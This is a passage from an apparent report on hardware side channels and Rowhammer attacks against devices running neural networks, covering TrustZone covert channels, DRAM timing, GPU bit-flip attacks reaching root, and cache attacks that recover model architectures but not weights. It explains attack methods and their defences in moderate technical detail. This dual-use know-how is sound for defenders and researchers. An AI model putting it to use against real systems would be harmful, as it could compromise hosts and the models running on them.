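Ryan's attack exploited a legitimate service that leaked data by accident. *Prime+Count* (Cho, Zhang, Doupe, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) measured how fast a malicious secure-world application could deliberately send data out, even if a strict monitor checked its ordinary messages. The application fills a chosen number of cache lines, and a cooperating program in the normal world counts how many of its own lines have been evicted.

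Counting cache misses works well despite the noise on Arm chips. On one development board, the switch between worlds alone caused about 18 misses, scattered over 128 sets. These extra misses make it hard to tell which sets the sender touched, but they change the total only modestly. The two programs divide the possible totals into ranges and assign one message to each.

Cho and colleagues measured a top speed of 27 kilobytes a second for the channel, on a Samsung television with both programs sharing a core. The sender was signalling zeros by leaving the cache untouched, and the rate dropped to about 10 kilobytes a second when it filled the cache. Between different cores, the channel carried at most 95 bytes a second.

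In 2024 Chen, Pashrashid and colleagues, in *Prime+Reset*, described a faster channel that does not depend on what the cache contains. It uses the prefetcher, a part of the processor that detects regular patterns in a program's reads and loads the next block before the program requests it. On the board they tested, each core had its own share of the L2 prefetcher, so one core could not push out another core's patterns. But a memory fault on any core erased the patterns of every core in the same cluster. The sender causes a fault to signal a one and does nothing to signal a zero. The receiver then checks whether the prefetcher still holds its pattern. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that the reset is a hardware feature.

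This channel carried 776 kibibits a second (one kibibit is 1,024 bits) from the secure world to the normal world, with 1.8% of the bits wrong. Chen and colleagues call that a 70-fold improvement over a channel that carried 12 kibibits a second. But it is less than four times as fast as Prime+Count, whose top speed on a single core works out at about 214 kibibits a second.

Both experiments show that the worlds share some state, but neither shows that a program would unintentionally leak a secret through it. A signing service, for example, does not cause memory faults that encode its key. Cho and colleagues write that extracting keys by counting lines may be "difficult if not impossible".

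A covert channel therefore threatens a model's weights only if malicious code is already running in the secure world and can read them. At 776 kibibits a second, that code would take less than two and a half minutes to send the 14 megabytes of MobileNetV2, and about 39 hours to send a 14-gigabyte language model.

### Flushing at world switches

The most direct defence against Prime+Probe is to empty the shared caches whenever a core switches worlds. The observer then finds all of its data gone, whatever the victim did. Some devices do this in part. Later firmware for the Nexus 5X cleared the branch target buffer at each switch, which blocked Ryan's method of reading the masks, but it did not clear the L1 caches. On the board that Chen and colleagues tested, the L1 data cache was already empty after a switch, and the branch predictor showed no leak. Whether code in one world can spy on the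 other through a single core therefore depends on the chip and its firmware.

Liu, Yu and colleagues estimated in *On the Cost-Effectiveness of TrustZone Defense on ARM Platform* that flushing the cache at each exit from the secure world added less than 20% to running time on Cortex-A, the family of processors used in phones, and less than 10% on Cortex-M, Arm's microcontroller family. The overhead grew as switches between worlds became more frequent.

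These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers tested world switches in QEMU, a processor emulator that does not reproduce the cache delays of a real chip. Their microcontroller had no built-in cache, so they used a region of ordinary memory instead. They also assumed an honest operating system, whereas a hostile one could force far more switches than normal use requires.

Flushing the cache also fails to stop an observer on another core, as Lipp and colleagues found on the Galaxy S6. Flushing does not close the prefetcher channel either. Chen and colleagues suggest switching the prefetcher off, but did not measure how much that would slow the processor.

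Ryan considered a related defence, in which the secure monitor blocks malicious attempts by the normal world to interrupt a secure service. The monitor would have to distinguish malicious interrupts from legitimate ones, and any delay to the legitimate ones could make the phone unacceptably slow.

### Partitioning and locking

If each world had its own part of the cache, neither could evict the other's data. Liu and colleagues review several designs of this kind, including a partitioned cache that Page investigated in 2005 and one by Wang and Lee that locks sensitive data in place. They describe the overhead of Wang and Lee's designs as low, but add that such defences need hardware that ordinary processors lack.

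Locking suits small secrets such as the four AES tables, which take up 4 kilobytes and would fit easily into a phone's L2 cache. The weights of even a small network such as MobileNetV2 would not fit, and any weights left unlocked would still compete with the normal world for space. A fixed partition avoids this problem because the secure world evicts only its own data, but it brings back the idle space that Arm avoided by sharing the cache.

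Newer Arm designs include an optional control called Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM), which lets system software limit how much of a shared cache each program can fill. It is mainly meant to stop one program from slowing another down. It can protect a secret from a hostile operating system only if the operating system cannot change the limits. GPU makers have also begun to partition their caches.

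### Randomised placement

Hardware can also make a cache's observable behaviour harder to interpret. Another of Wang and Lee's designs shuffles the assignment of memory addresses to cache sets, so that a slow set no longer identifies a particular address. A design by Liu and Lee, called random fill, loads a randomly chosen neighbour of the requested block instead of the block itself. Both designs need new hardware.

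Software can imitate this, but it slows the program considerably. Liu and colleagues cite work by Crane and co-authors, who made an AES program vary its path through the code and add meaningless cache accesses. Encryption took 1.76 to 2.02 times as long when the pattern of extra accesses was fixed, and 2.39 to 2.87 times as long when it changed as the program ran. The protection is only probabilistic, so an attacker who collects enough measurements may still find a pattern. Shuffling the sets also doesn't hide how many of them a program fills, which is what Prime+Count measures.

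### Data-oblivious code

Data-oblivious code prevents the leak at its source. A manufacturer can deliver it as a software update, without new hardware, but it adds work to every sensitive operation. Qualcomm's lookup, for example, read eight table entries to use one. Ryan considers data-oblivious code an effective defence, provided that programmers know exactly which values are secret.

Qualcomm's masks show how easily a team can miss a step. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, can also introduce a leak that the programmer took care to avoid. Arm's *Security Recommendations* (April 2026) warned that modern versions of Clang, a widely used compiler, may do this. On some platforms, one of Clang's optimizations makes the running time of padding checks, which verify the filler bytes in a decrypted message, depend on secret data. A developer therefore has to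 inspect the compiled program as well as the source code.

Arm has added a processor feature called Data Independent Timing, which makes certain instructions take the same time whatever values they work on. It does not hide which addresses a program reads, so an unprotected table lookup would still leak through the cache.

### Separate security processors

A secret that stays on a separate security chip never enters the main processor, so it cannot leak through that processor's caches. Ryan recommends this separation as a long-term answer to attacks of this type. Google's Pixel 2, released in late 2017, contained a dedicated security chip, and Android 9 later introduced support for StrongBox, a version of the keystore that runs on such a chip.

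The disadvantages are the ones Arm listed in 2008 when it argued against a second processor. A small security chip can sign a challenge but cannot run a large neural network. It could hold the key that decrypts a model's file, but the main processor would still have to handle the decrypted weights.

### Arm's position on who must prevent leaks

Arm holds that programmers are responsible for preventing these leaks. It said so in 2023, after researchers from the University of Minho in Portugal demonstrated a timing attack on Cortex-M microcontrollers with TrustZone. Pinto, one of the researchers, said that they could "basically break all security isolation guarantees" in such chips. According to the technology news site Computing, Arm replied that the attack was not a failure of the architecture, because TrustZone on these chips does not claim to stop leaks through a program's control flow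 or its pattern of memory accesses. In Arm's view, programmers should make sure that neither depends on a secret, as cryptography libraries commonly do.

Chip makers and firmware developers have taken a similar position. STMicroelectronics, which sells microcontrollers with Arm cores, responded to the same research by saying that it does not promote or claim protection for programs whose control flow or memory accesses depend on secrets. Trusted Firmware's *Introduction to Physical protection for MCU developers*, published in August 2023, lists side channels among the attacks that TrustZone "cannot address".

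These statements concern microcontrollers, but Arm said the problem could affect any code of this kind. For phone and server processors, Arm's *Platform Security Guide for A-Profile* (2021) includes recommendations for resisting side-channel attacks, but no compliance programme requires chip makers to follow them.

Arm's position is consistent with the evidence, since Ryan's attack relied on branches that Qualcomm could have removed. But it makes the security of each product depend on every programmer who handles a secret, and on every compiler they use. The key leaked even though Qualcomm's programmers knew about cache attacks and wrote code to resist them.

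Researchers have continued to find leaks in Arm's processors. Arm's *Security Centre* lists an update on a side channel through the translation lookaside buffer and another on leaks involving memory tagging, a feature that helps catch programming errors. Both entries are dated March 2025, although Arm first published the memory tagging notice in December 2023.

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture, the Armv9 extension that adds two more worlds, only partly changes this division of responsibility. It protects virtual machines called realms from the hypervisor and the secure world. In a presentation, Arm (2022) listed known side channels, such as Spectre and Meltdown, among the threats to realms. These attacks trick a processor into briefly using data that it should not, and often recover the data through the cache. Arm therefore treats some side channels as threats to a realm, whereas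 its 2023 statement left those on microcontrollers to the programmer. But realms still share caches with the rest of the machine, and their protection still depends on software that uses the processor's defences correctly.

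## 2016 to 2026: timing and bit flips in shared DRAM

Flushing or partitioning a cache doesn't protect the DRAM behind it, which all the processors in a machine normally share. DRAM timing exposes a program's activity, as cache timing does, though in less detail. A program that reads its own memory in certain patterns can also change bits in memory that belongs to someone else. In 2026, researchers used this fault to take over computers through their graphics cards.

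### Banks, rows and the row buffer

A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Cells form rows, and rows form banks, which can work in parallel. On a PC, a row typically holds 8 kilobytes, and a bank has about 16,000 to 131,000 rows.

Before a processor can read from a row, the bank has to copy the whole row into its row buffer. The row then stays open, so another read from it, called a row hit, is quick. In a row conflict, the processor needs a different row in the same bank and has to wait while the bank closes one row and opens the other. *Revisiting Main Memory-Based Covert and Side Channel Attacks* (2024) reports that a conflict takes 74 processor cycles longer than a hit, a difference that ordinary software can detect.

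A DRAM bank's row buffer acts as a cache that holds one row, and all programs with data in that bank share it. Suppose an observer keeps reading row 5. Its reads are quick as long as nobody else uses the bank. If a victim reads row 9, the bank closes row 5, and the observer's next read is slow.

A victim can also speed up an observer's reads. Operating systems usually allocate memory in 4-kilobyte pages, so one row can hold data from two programs. If both have data in row 5, the observer can open a different row, wait, and then read its own part of row 5. A fast read suggests that the victim opened row 5 during the wait. Gruss's thesis, *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017), compares the first method to Prime+Probe and the second to Flush+Reload, a cache attack on memory that both programs can read. The DRAM versions work even when the two programs share no data.

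### DRAMA: spying from another processor

Pessl, Gruss and colleagues (2015) turned this effect into an attack in *DRAMA*, presented at USENIX Security in 2016. They had in mind cloud servers with two processors that use the same DRAM but have separate caches. Because the caches are separate, a customer on one processor cannot run Prime+Probe against a customer on the other. The one known cache attack that worked across processors needed memory that both customers could read, and cloud companies commonly turn off such sharing.

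An observer needs memory in the same bank as the victim's, but the rule that assigns addresses to banks is often secret. Intel, unlike AMD, does not publish its rule. Pessl and colleagues worked out the rules by measuring signals at the memory sockets and by timing pairs of addresses in software. Alternating between two addresses is slow only if they lie in different rows of the same bank. They did this for five Intel PC processors, a server with two Xeon processors, and five phone chips, including the one in the Samsung Galaxy S6.

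Their covert channel carried up to 2.1 million bits a second on a desktop PC and 1.6 million between the server's two processors. Between virtual machines on separate processors, it reached 596,000 bits a second with 0.4% of the bits wrong. That is slightly faster than the 536,000 they cite for a Prime+Probe channel, which works only within one processor. They also built a side channel that automatically located and monitored a victim's memory accesses, such as those caused by user input or by requests to a server.

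DRAM timing gives a much coarser view than a cache attack. An 8-kilobyte row holds 128 times as much data as a 64-byte cache line, and the observer needs data in the victim's row to get even that resolution. Otherwise, a row conflict reveals only that the victim used some other row in the bank. Each of the desktop PC's 32 banks covered 1/32 of its memory, whereas a set in the Galaxy S6's larger L2 cache covers 1/2,048.

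DRAM timing also doesn't reveal accesses served from a cache. The AES tables from the earlier attacks would normally stay in the cache, and they could fit in half a DRAM row anyway. A large neural network is more exposed to DRAM timing because the processor has to fetch its weights from DRAM on every run. As with cache timing, an observer might learn when a layer starts and how much it reads, but normally not the values of its weights.

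### Two worlds in the same banks

TrustZone's memory controller separates the secure and normal worlds by address, without reserving banks for either. Controllers generally spread addresses over many banks so that the banks can work in parallel, so both worlds may well have rows in the same bank. A read by the secure world could then close a row that the normal world was using. The controller would not block either world's reads, because each would be reading only its own memory.

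Researchers do not appear to have demonstrated a row-buffer leak between the two worlds. Chen and colleagues examined TrustZone's hardware one component at a time and report leaks through the L2 cache, the directory that keeps caches consistent, the performance counters and the L2 prefetcher. They do not include the row buffer, but they also list no test of DRAM, so the omission is weak evidence that the row buffer does not leak between the worlds.

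### Rowhammer: changing memory without access to it

Rowhammer is a fault in DRAM rather than a timing channel. Opening a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. The chip regularly refreshes every cell, which normally restores the charge before any bits flip. But if a program opens the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows can lose enough charge for their bits to flip.

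Kim and co-authors described the effect in 2014. Pessl and colleagues explain that it got worse as manufacturers packed cells more densely, because smaller cells hold less charge. Random memory accesses almost never cause such errors, so an attacker has to produce them deliberately. Pessl and colleagues also recount two early attacks by Seaborn. One flipped a bit in a page table, the record of which physical memory a program may use, to gain control of a Linux system. The other escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code.

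Row-buffer timing helps with such attacks, because an attacker has to know which addresses are in neighbouring rows of the same bank. The address rules that Pessl and colleagues recovered made Rowhammer practical on DDR4, then the newest memory for PCs.

The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that Carru also used Rowhammer bit flips to get past TrustZone's protection and extract RSA keys. The memory controller blocks requests for secure addresses, but a Rowhammer attacker requests only its own addresses. The survey describes the attack as relatively easy to prevent, because it works only where normal-world memory lies next to a row of secure memory. Putting the secure world's data on a separate memory device would make the attack impractical.

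### GPUHammer: damaging a model

GPUs have their own memory. Workstation and gaming cards mostly use GDDR, while large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6. They had to work out an undocumented memory layout, cope with slower accesses and more frequent refreshes than on a CPU, and evade target row refresh, a built-in defence that looks for rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early.

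*GPUHammer* reports at most eight bit flips across four memory banks, but a single flip can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, and flipping one of its bits can change the value by a factor of 65,536. A weight of 0.2 would become roughly 13,100, which can overwhelm everything else the layer computes. The University of Toronto, where the researchers work, reports that one model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. The attack damaged the weights without revealing them, and one user could do the same to another user's model on a GPU they share by taking turns.

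NVIDIA responded with an advisory on 9 July 2025, according to a news report that Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. The researchers had run their attack with error-correcting code (ECC) off. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA recommended switching it on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs enable ECC automatically if their memory chips have built-in error correction.

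### GPUBreach: from a flipped bit to root

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) pointed out that the GPUHammer team had tested only one GPU and only degraded a neural network. In 2026, GDDRHammer and two other projects, GeForge and GPUBreach, went further by attacking the GPU's page tables. A bit flip in a page table can redirect a program's requests to memory it should not be able to reach. If that memory contains another page table, the program can rewrite that table and give itself access to the rest of the memory.

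All three attacks extended this access from the GPU to the host computer, but under different conditions. A host can use an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) to restrict which parts of its memory a device may access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in the firmware settings. GPUBreach, which the Toronto group announced on 3 April, worked even with the IOMMU on and obtained root (full administrative control) on the host. Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* describes how an ordinary GPU program gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, then used that access to attack the CPU.

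NVIDIA's advice from the previous year still worked. All of these attacks produced so few flips that error correction could repair them.

### How error correction fails

Error correction stores extra bits that the hardware uses to check the data. In a simplified version, the memory stores each bit as four copies, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one copy of a 0 flips, giving 0001, the hardware restores the nearest valid pattern, 0000. If two copies flip, giving 0011, the hardware can detect the error but can't correct it, because both valid patterns are equally near. If three flip, giving 0111, the nearest valid pattern is 1111, so the hardware flips the remaining 0 and records a successful repair even though the value is now wrong.

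Practical codes protect many bits with a few extra ones, but they can fail in the same way. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer in *GPUThor* that the A6000 protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. This code corrects one flip in each such group and detects two, but three can look like one. Error correction therefore works as long as flips are too rare to fall close together.

GPUThor caused far more bit flips than earlier GPU attacks. Rowhammer programs open decoy rows so that the built-in defence misses the rows doing the damage, and the earlier GPU attacks opened each decoy as often as each damaging row. Lin and colleagues found a way to open the damaging rows more often than the decoys, and to do so when the defence was not acting. With error correction off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory (the RTX A4000,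 A4500, A5000 and A6000). Blacksmith, a leading attack on CPU memory, had reached 550,000 on DDR4.

The table compares the five attacks on the A6000. All the flip counts come from tests without error correction.

| Attack | Average flips per bank | Furthest result | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2 | damaged a model | off | not relevant |
| GeForge | 2.2 | took over the host | off | off |
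| GPUBreach | 5.6 | took over the host | off | on |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | took over the host | off | off |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | took over the host | on | on, in one case |

### What GPUThor achieved with error correction on

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack obtained root on all four cards with error correction on. The paper shows this only for the A6000. The researchers had rented the other three from a cloud provider that left error correction off and did not let them enable it, so that provider's customers could not follow NVIDIA's advice. With error correction off, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards, at spacings that should defeat error correction.

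Lin and colleagues tested four banks of the A6000 with error correction on and found 94 double errors and one triple error. The triple error gave them root with the IOMMU on, because the GPU treated it as a successful repair and kept running. The GPU detects double errors but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs, and in that time a program can use the corrupted page table. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in positions suitable for this attack, which gave root only with the IOMMU off.

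The strongest result therefore depends on a single triple error. But the four banks make up only about half a gigabyte of the card's 48 GB, so the rest of the memory may well contain more triple errors.

The attack can also take much longer than the widely quoted 1.1 minutes, which applies to an A6000 with error correction off. With error correction on, the researchers needed about four days to find usable errors, and the final stage then took less than two minutes.

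Crashing the card is much easier. A double error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it. The researchers caused about one an hour on the A6000, though CyberInsider and The Next Web both reported one every two hours. In less than 18 hours, one bank had nine such errors, and the card marked itself as defective.

The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, and OSG warns against treating error correction alone as a complete defence. NVIDIA also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share GPUs, and choose data-centre products where they need more assurance. A new driver cannot fully fix the problem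 because the flaw is in the hardware.

### Why root matters more than timing

Timing normally reveals nothing about the values of a model's weights, but an attacker with root can read them directly. Encrypting the model file does not prevent this, because the GPU has to compute with decrypted weights.

The attacker may not need root. GPUBreach could read all of the GPU's memory before it took over the host, and that memory holds the weights of every model loaded on the card.

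A trusted execution environment should keep the weights safe even from an attacker with root access. The attacker would need a further weakness, such as the one Carru exploited, to read a model in TrustZone's secure world. The GPU attacks ran on workstation cards without this kind of protection, so they do not show whether Rowhammer could defeat a confidential GPU.

### Memory in which no flips appeared

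Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on other rented cards, testing one gigabyte of memory on each. They found no flips on an A30 (HBM2), an RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), or newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reported no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e.

These results are reassuring for owners of large models, who mostly use data-centre GPUs with HBM, but they do not prove that HBM is immune. The researchers had developed their patterns on the vulnerable cards, and they suggest that the others may have a different built-in defence that requires a more sophisticated attack. The type of memory is also not the only factor, since an A10 showed no flips although it has GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards.

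The Next Web published two claims that went beyond the paper's tests. It relayed a report that the attack could still obtain root on the A100, a data-centre GPU, but the paper reports no bit flips on that GPU and argues only that a triple error would get past its error correction. The Next Web also wrote that the researchers had found no flips in GDDR7, but the paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested.

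### Defences that leak through timing

Stronger error correction would make triple errors less useful to an attacker, but it would take up more memory and could slow the GPU. The existing scheme already uses 6.25% of the memory and slows some programs by as much as 10%. Lin and colleagues also recommend defences inside the memory, including per-row activation counting (PRAC), which is already part of the DDR5 standard for CPU memory. The memory chip counts how often programs open each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before the count gets dangerously high.

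Such defences can bring back the timing problem. An extra refresh briefly delays other accesses, so another program may notice the delay and infer how heavily a victim has been using certain rows. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) identifies a leak of this kind in PRAC and proposes a low-overhead change that would remove it. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (2025) examines the problem across several defences. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated side channels in GPU memory that exploit refresh management, another defence that Lin and colleagues recommend. These defences are still worthwhile for someone protecting a model's weights, because a bit flip can lead to a complete copy, while a delay reveals only a pattern of use.

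## 2018 to 2021: cache timing reveals a network's architecture but not its weights

In 2018 two groups of researchers used cache attacks, which others had developed to recover encryption keys, on neural networks. The networks ran on Intel processors without a secure world or other protected environment. Both groups recovered architectures, in one case down to the sizes of individual layers, but neither recovered any weights. Later attacks needed fewer favourable conditions but also recovered only architectures.

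### Counting layers in a shared framework

Developers usually build neural networks with a framework, such as Google's TensorFlow, which has a ready-made function for each type of layer. If two programs on one machine use the same framework, the operating system normally keeps a single copy of the framework's code in memory for both. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, exploited that shared copy in an attack called DeepRecon.

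DeepRecon uses Flush+Reload. The observer removes a piece of shared code from the cache, waits, and times its own read of that code. A fast read means the victim ran the code in the meantime. By watching the functions for eight kinds of operation, the observer can count a network's layers and list them in order. The observer needs only ordinary user privileges and never has to send the network an input. The functions belong to a part of the framework that runs regardless of which hardware does the arithmetic, so the researchers expected the method to work even when a GPU did the multiplications.

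Hong and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition networks with published architectures. These included VGG19, a plain chain of 19 layers, and ResNet50, a deeper network with shortcuts that carry some layers' outputs past the layers that follow. VGG19 contains 62 operations of the kinds that DeepRecon counts, and ResNet50 contains about 170. Averaged over ten runs, DeepRecon's counts were off by a total of 1.1 for VGG19 and 2.3 for ResNet50. Simple classifiers trained on such counts picked the right network out of the 13 about 90% of the time on average. The 100% figure emphasized in the paper comes from the best classifier.

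These counts don't reveal how large each layer is. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and it calls the same function once whether it has 64 filters or 512. An observer who recognises ResNet50 can look up the sizes, but an observer of an unpublished network would learn only part of its architecture.

### How multiplication in blocks gives away layer sizes

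Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, recovered sizes as well. They released a first version two months before DeepRecon and published the final one at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. Their attack monitors the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's computation.

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs has a weight matrix of 1,000 by 500. Anyone who learns the matrix's dimensions knows how many inputs and outputs the layer has. Software commonly turns a convolutional layer into a matrix multiplication too, using a weight matrix with one row for each filter and one column for each weight in a filter. Suppose a layer has 128 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in 64 channels (the images that the previous layer produced). Its matrix has 128 rows and 3 × 3 × 64 = 576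 columns. An observer who measures 576 columns and knows that the previous layer had 64 filters can divide 576 by 64 to get 9, and infer that the filters are 3 pixels wide.

Cache timing reveals these dimensions because libraries for matrix arithmetic split large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, and finish with one block before loading the next. Without the blocks, a program would keep fetching the same numbers from DRAM, because large matrices do not fit in the cache whole. The block size is usually fixed, and in an open-source library anyone can look it up.

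If a library handles 100 rows at a time, a matrix of 300 rows takes three rounds and a matrix of 700 takes seven. Each round copies a block into place and multiplies it using the same few functions, so it leaves a burst of activity in the same cache sets. An observer who counts six full bursts and then one half as long can infer that the matrix has about 650 rows. Real libraries divide all the dimensions this way in nested loops, and the order in which copying and multiplying alternate shows which loop the program is in. A longer pause between multiplications can also indicate a shortcut, because the program needs extra time to add two layers' outputs together.

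Small matrices are harder to measure, because the observer has no full block to compare with and can only estimate a range. Yan and colleagues narrowed the range by using the fact that neighbouring layers have to fit together. For one layer of ResNet-50, they could tell only that each filter produced between 524 and 1,536 values. The layer before it had produced about 3,072. A network can shrink an image only by a whole number in each direction, so the new figure had to be 3,072 divided by 1, 4, 9 or another square. Only 3,072/4 = 768 was in the range. The true number was 784, but the estimate still correctly showed that the network halved the image's width and height at that point.

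### From trillions of candidates to sixteen

Yan and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on a workstation with a four-core Xeon processor. They tried two arithmetic libraries, the open-source OpenBLAS and Intel's closed-source MKL, which they reverse-engineered. The table gives the number of architectures that remained possible in each case.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
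| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The attack did worst on MKL with Prime+Probe because MKL multiplies small matrices with a different routine, which leaves a much fainter pattern. Prime+Probe is the more realistic method in a cloud because customers' programs seldom share memory there.

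The number of candidate architectures at the start depends heavily on what is counted. Yan and colleagues allowed 32 possible numbers of filters (multiples of 64) and 11 possible filter widths, which makes 352 options for a convolutional layer. They counted only the five distinct layers of VGG-16, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, candidates. Their 2018 version had put the starting number above 10³⁵, which is roughly what the same options give for all 16 layers. Both versions ended with 16 candidates, which is the more useful figure because it is how many networks an attacker would have to try.

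Even that number depends on the network having a conventional design. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 use square filters, and their filter counts are multiples of 64. If a network didn't follow these conventions, the list of candidates might not include its actual architecture.

### Attacks without shared code

Both 2018 attacks required the observer to study the victim's software beforehand to find which functions to watch. GANRED, by Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava, removed this requirement. It won the best paper award at a cloud security workshop in November 2020, according to the University of Maryland's *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*. The observer builds its own network and uses Prime+Probe to compare that network's overall cache activity with the victim's. It tries every option for the first layer, keeps the one that matches best, and moves on to the second. Liu and Srivastava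 used this method to reconstruct the architectures of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and three versions of VGG.

The method can find only layers on its list of options. It also assumes that the same layer always leaves much the same trace, which isn't true of networks that have gone through a deep-learning compiler. These compilers, which companies such as Amazon and Meta use to run models faster, turn a whole network into one stand-alone program tuned to a particular processor. The program shares no library with other programs, and its code for a given layer varies from network to network.

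*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that the compiler's tuning reveals the architecture. The compiler picks block sizes and loops to suit each layer, so each combination of layer type and size produces its own repeating pattern in the cache. The researchers collected patterns from 30 known networks and trained a machine-learning system to match noisy Prime+Probe measurements to the closest pattern. They kept their two test networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data.

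By observing the last-level cache, which all the cores share, DeepCache identified every layer's type and size in three of the four combinations of network and compiler. In the fourth, ResNet18 compiled with TVM, it got 95.2% of the types and 92.6% of the size settings right. Observing the much smaller L1 cache gave poorer results, with between 72% and 96% of the size settings correct. The paper attributes the difference to the last-level cache having more sets, which lets it record more detail.

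DeepCache uses the layer sizes to narrow down how the layers connect, which it does not observe. One layer can feed another only if their dimensions match, and this reduced more than ten million possible arrangements to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. Cache Telepathy also reports a count of 16, but the two figures are not comparable because Cache Telepathy counted possible layer sizes as well.

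A trusted execution environment would have stopped some of these attacks. Intel SGX does not let an enclave share memory with other programs, which rules out Flush+Reload, and newer Xeon processors have non-inclusive last-level caches, which make attacks from another core harder. But in *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues recovered architectures from inside SGX enclaves. They used a hostile operating system to interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction and timed each step, much as Ryan had paused Qualcomm's signing code. Across three frameworks, they recovered between 93.6% and 97.3% of the architecture on average. This was not a cache attack, and it did not reveal weights.

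### Why the weights stay hidden

A two-by-two example shows what the observer cannot see. A layer takes two inputs, 3 and 1, stored at addresses 100 and 101. Its four weights are at addresses 200 to 203. To compute the first output, the program multiplies the first weight by the first input and the second weight by the second input, then adds the results. It does the same with the other two weights for the second output. The table follows this calculation for network A, with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and network B, with weights 5, −2, 7 and 6.

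| Step | Addresses read | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 100 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| 2 | 201, 101 | 2 × 1 = 2 | −2 × 1 = −2 |
| 3 | 202, 100 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| 4 | 203, 101 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6 × 1 = 6 |

Network A outputs 5 and 13 and network B outputs 13 and 27, but the second column is the same for both. An observer who saw every address, in order and without noise, could not tell the two networks apart. The observer could tell that the matrix is two by two, because a three-by-three matrix would have taken nine steps.

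An AES table lookup differs because the key helps determine the address. If the layer's program used each weight to choose an entry in a table starting at address 400, its first read would be at address 401 in network A and 405 in network B, and the observer would learn something about the weights.

This difference also explains why taking more measurements does not help an attacker recover the weights. Repeated noisy measurements of AES can reveal the key because each one contains a little information about it. In dense matrix multiplication, where the program uses every weight, the sequence of addresses does not depend on the weights' values, so observing it repeatedly reveals nothing about them.

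Hong and colleagues tested the point on TensorFlow. They changed the inputs and the weights and used a code-coverage tool to record which lines of code ran. The matrix multiplication ran the same way every time, and they could not estimate the inputs or the weights. They suggest that this is a general limit of cache attacks that watch a network's code, and that getting the weights would amount to reading the victim's memory directly. Their test covered one version of one framework, and it tracked which code ran, not the addresses it read data from. DeepCache, by Liu and colleagues, reached a compatible result for compiled networks. After taking the programs apart, they concluded that the structure of the loops depends on the architecture "regardless of model weights".

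The Cache Telepathy and DeepCache papers do not claim to recover a network's weights, though some accounts of this research suggest that they do. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), says that attacks such as these recovered "parameters", which normally means the weights. The confusion may come from "hyperparameters", both papers' term for layer sizes and similar settings.

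The same survey points out that weights are far larger than keys. The signing key that Ryan extracted had 256 bits, while the weights of MobileNetV2 take up 112 million bits.

### Where the argument breaks down

The example assumes that the program treats every number alike. Suppose the second weight in network A were 0 instead of 2. A program that skips multiplications by zero would leave out step 2 and not read address 101 at that point. The observer would then know that the second weight is zero, but not the values of the other three. Developers often prune a network, which means setting a large share of its weights to zero to make it smaller and faster. Software for pruned networks may store only the remaining weights and their positions, and the positions then determine which inputs the program reads.

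Branches cause a similar problem. Many networks apply a function called ReLU after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A program can run the same instructions for every number, or it can test each number and jump to different code if the number is negative. An observer who detects the jumps learns which numbers were negative, which depends on both the weights and the input.

The argument also covers only addresses and the order of operations. If a processor takes longer to multiply some numbers than others, the running time can depend on the weights even though the addresses do not.

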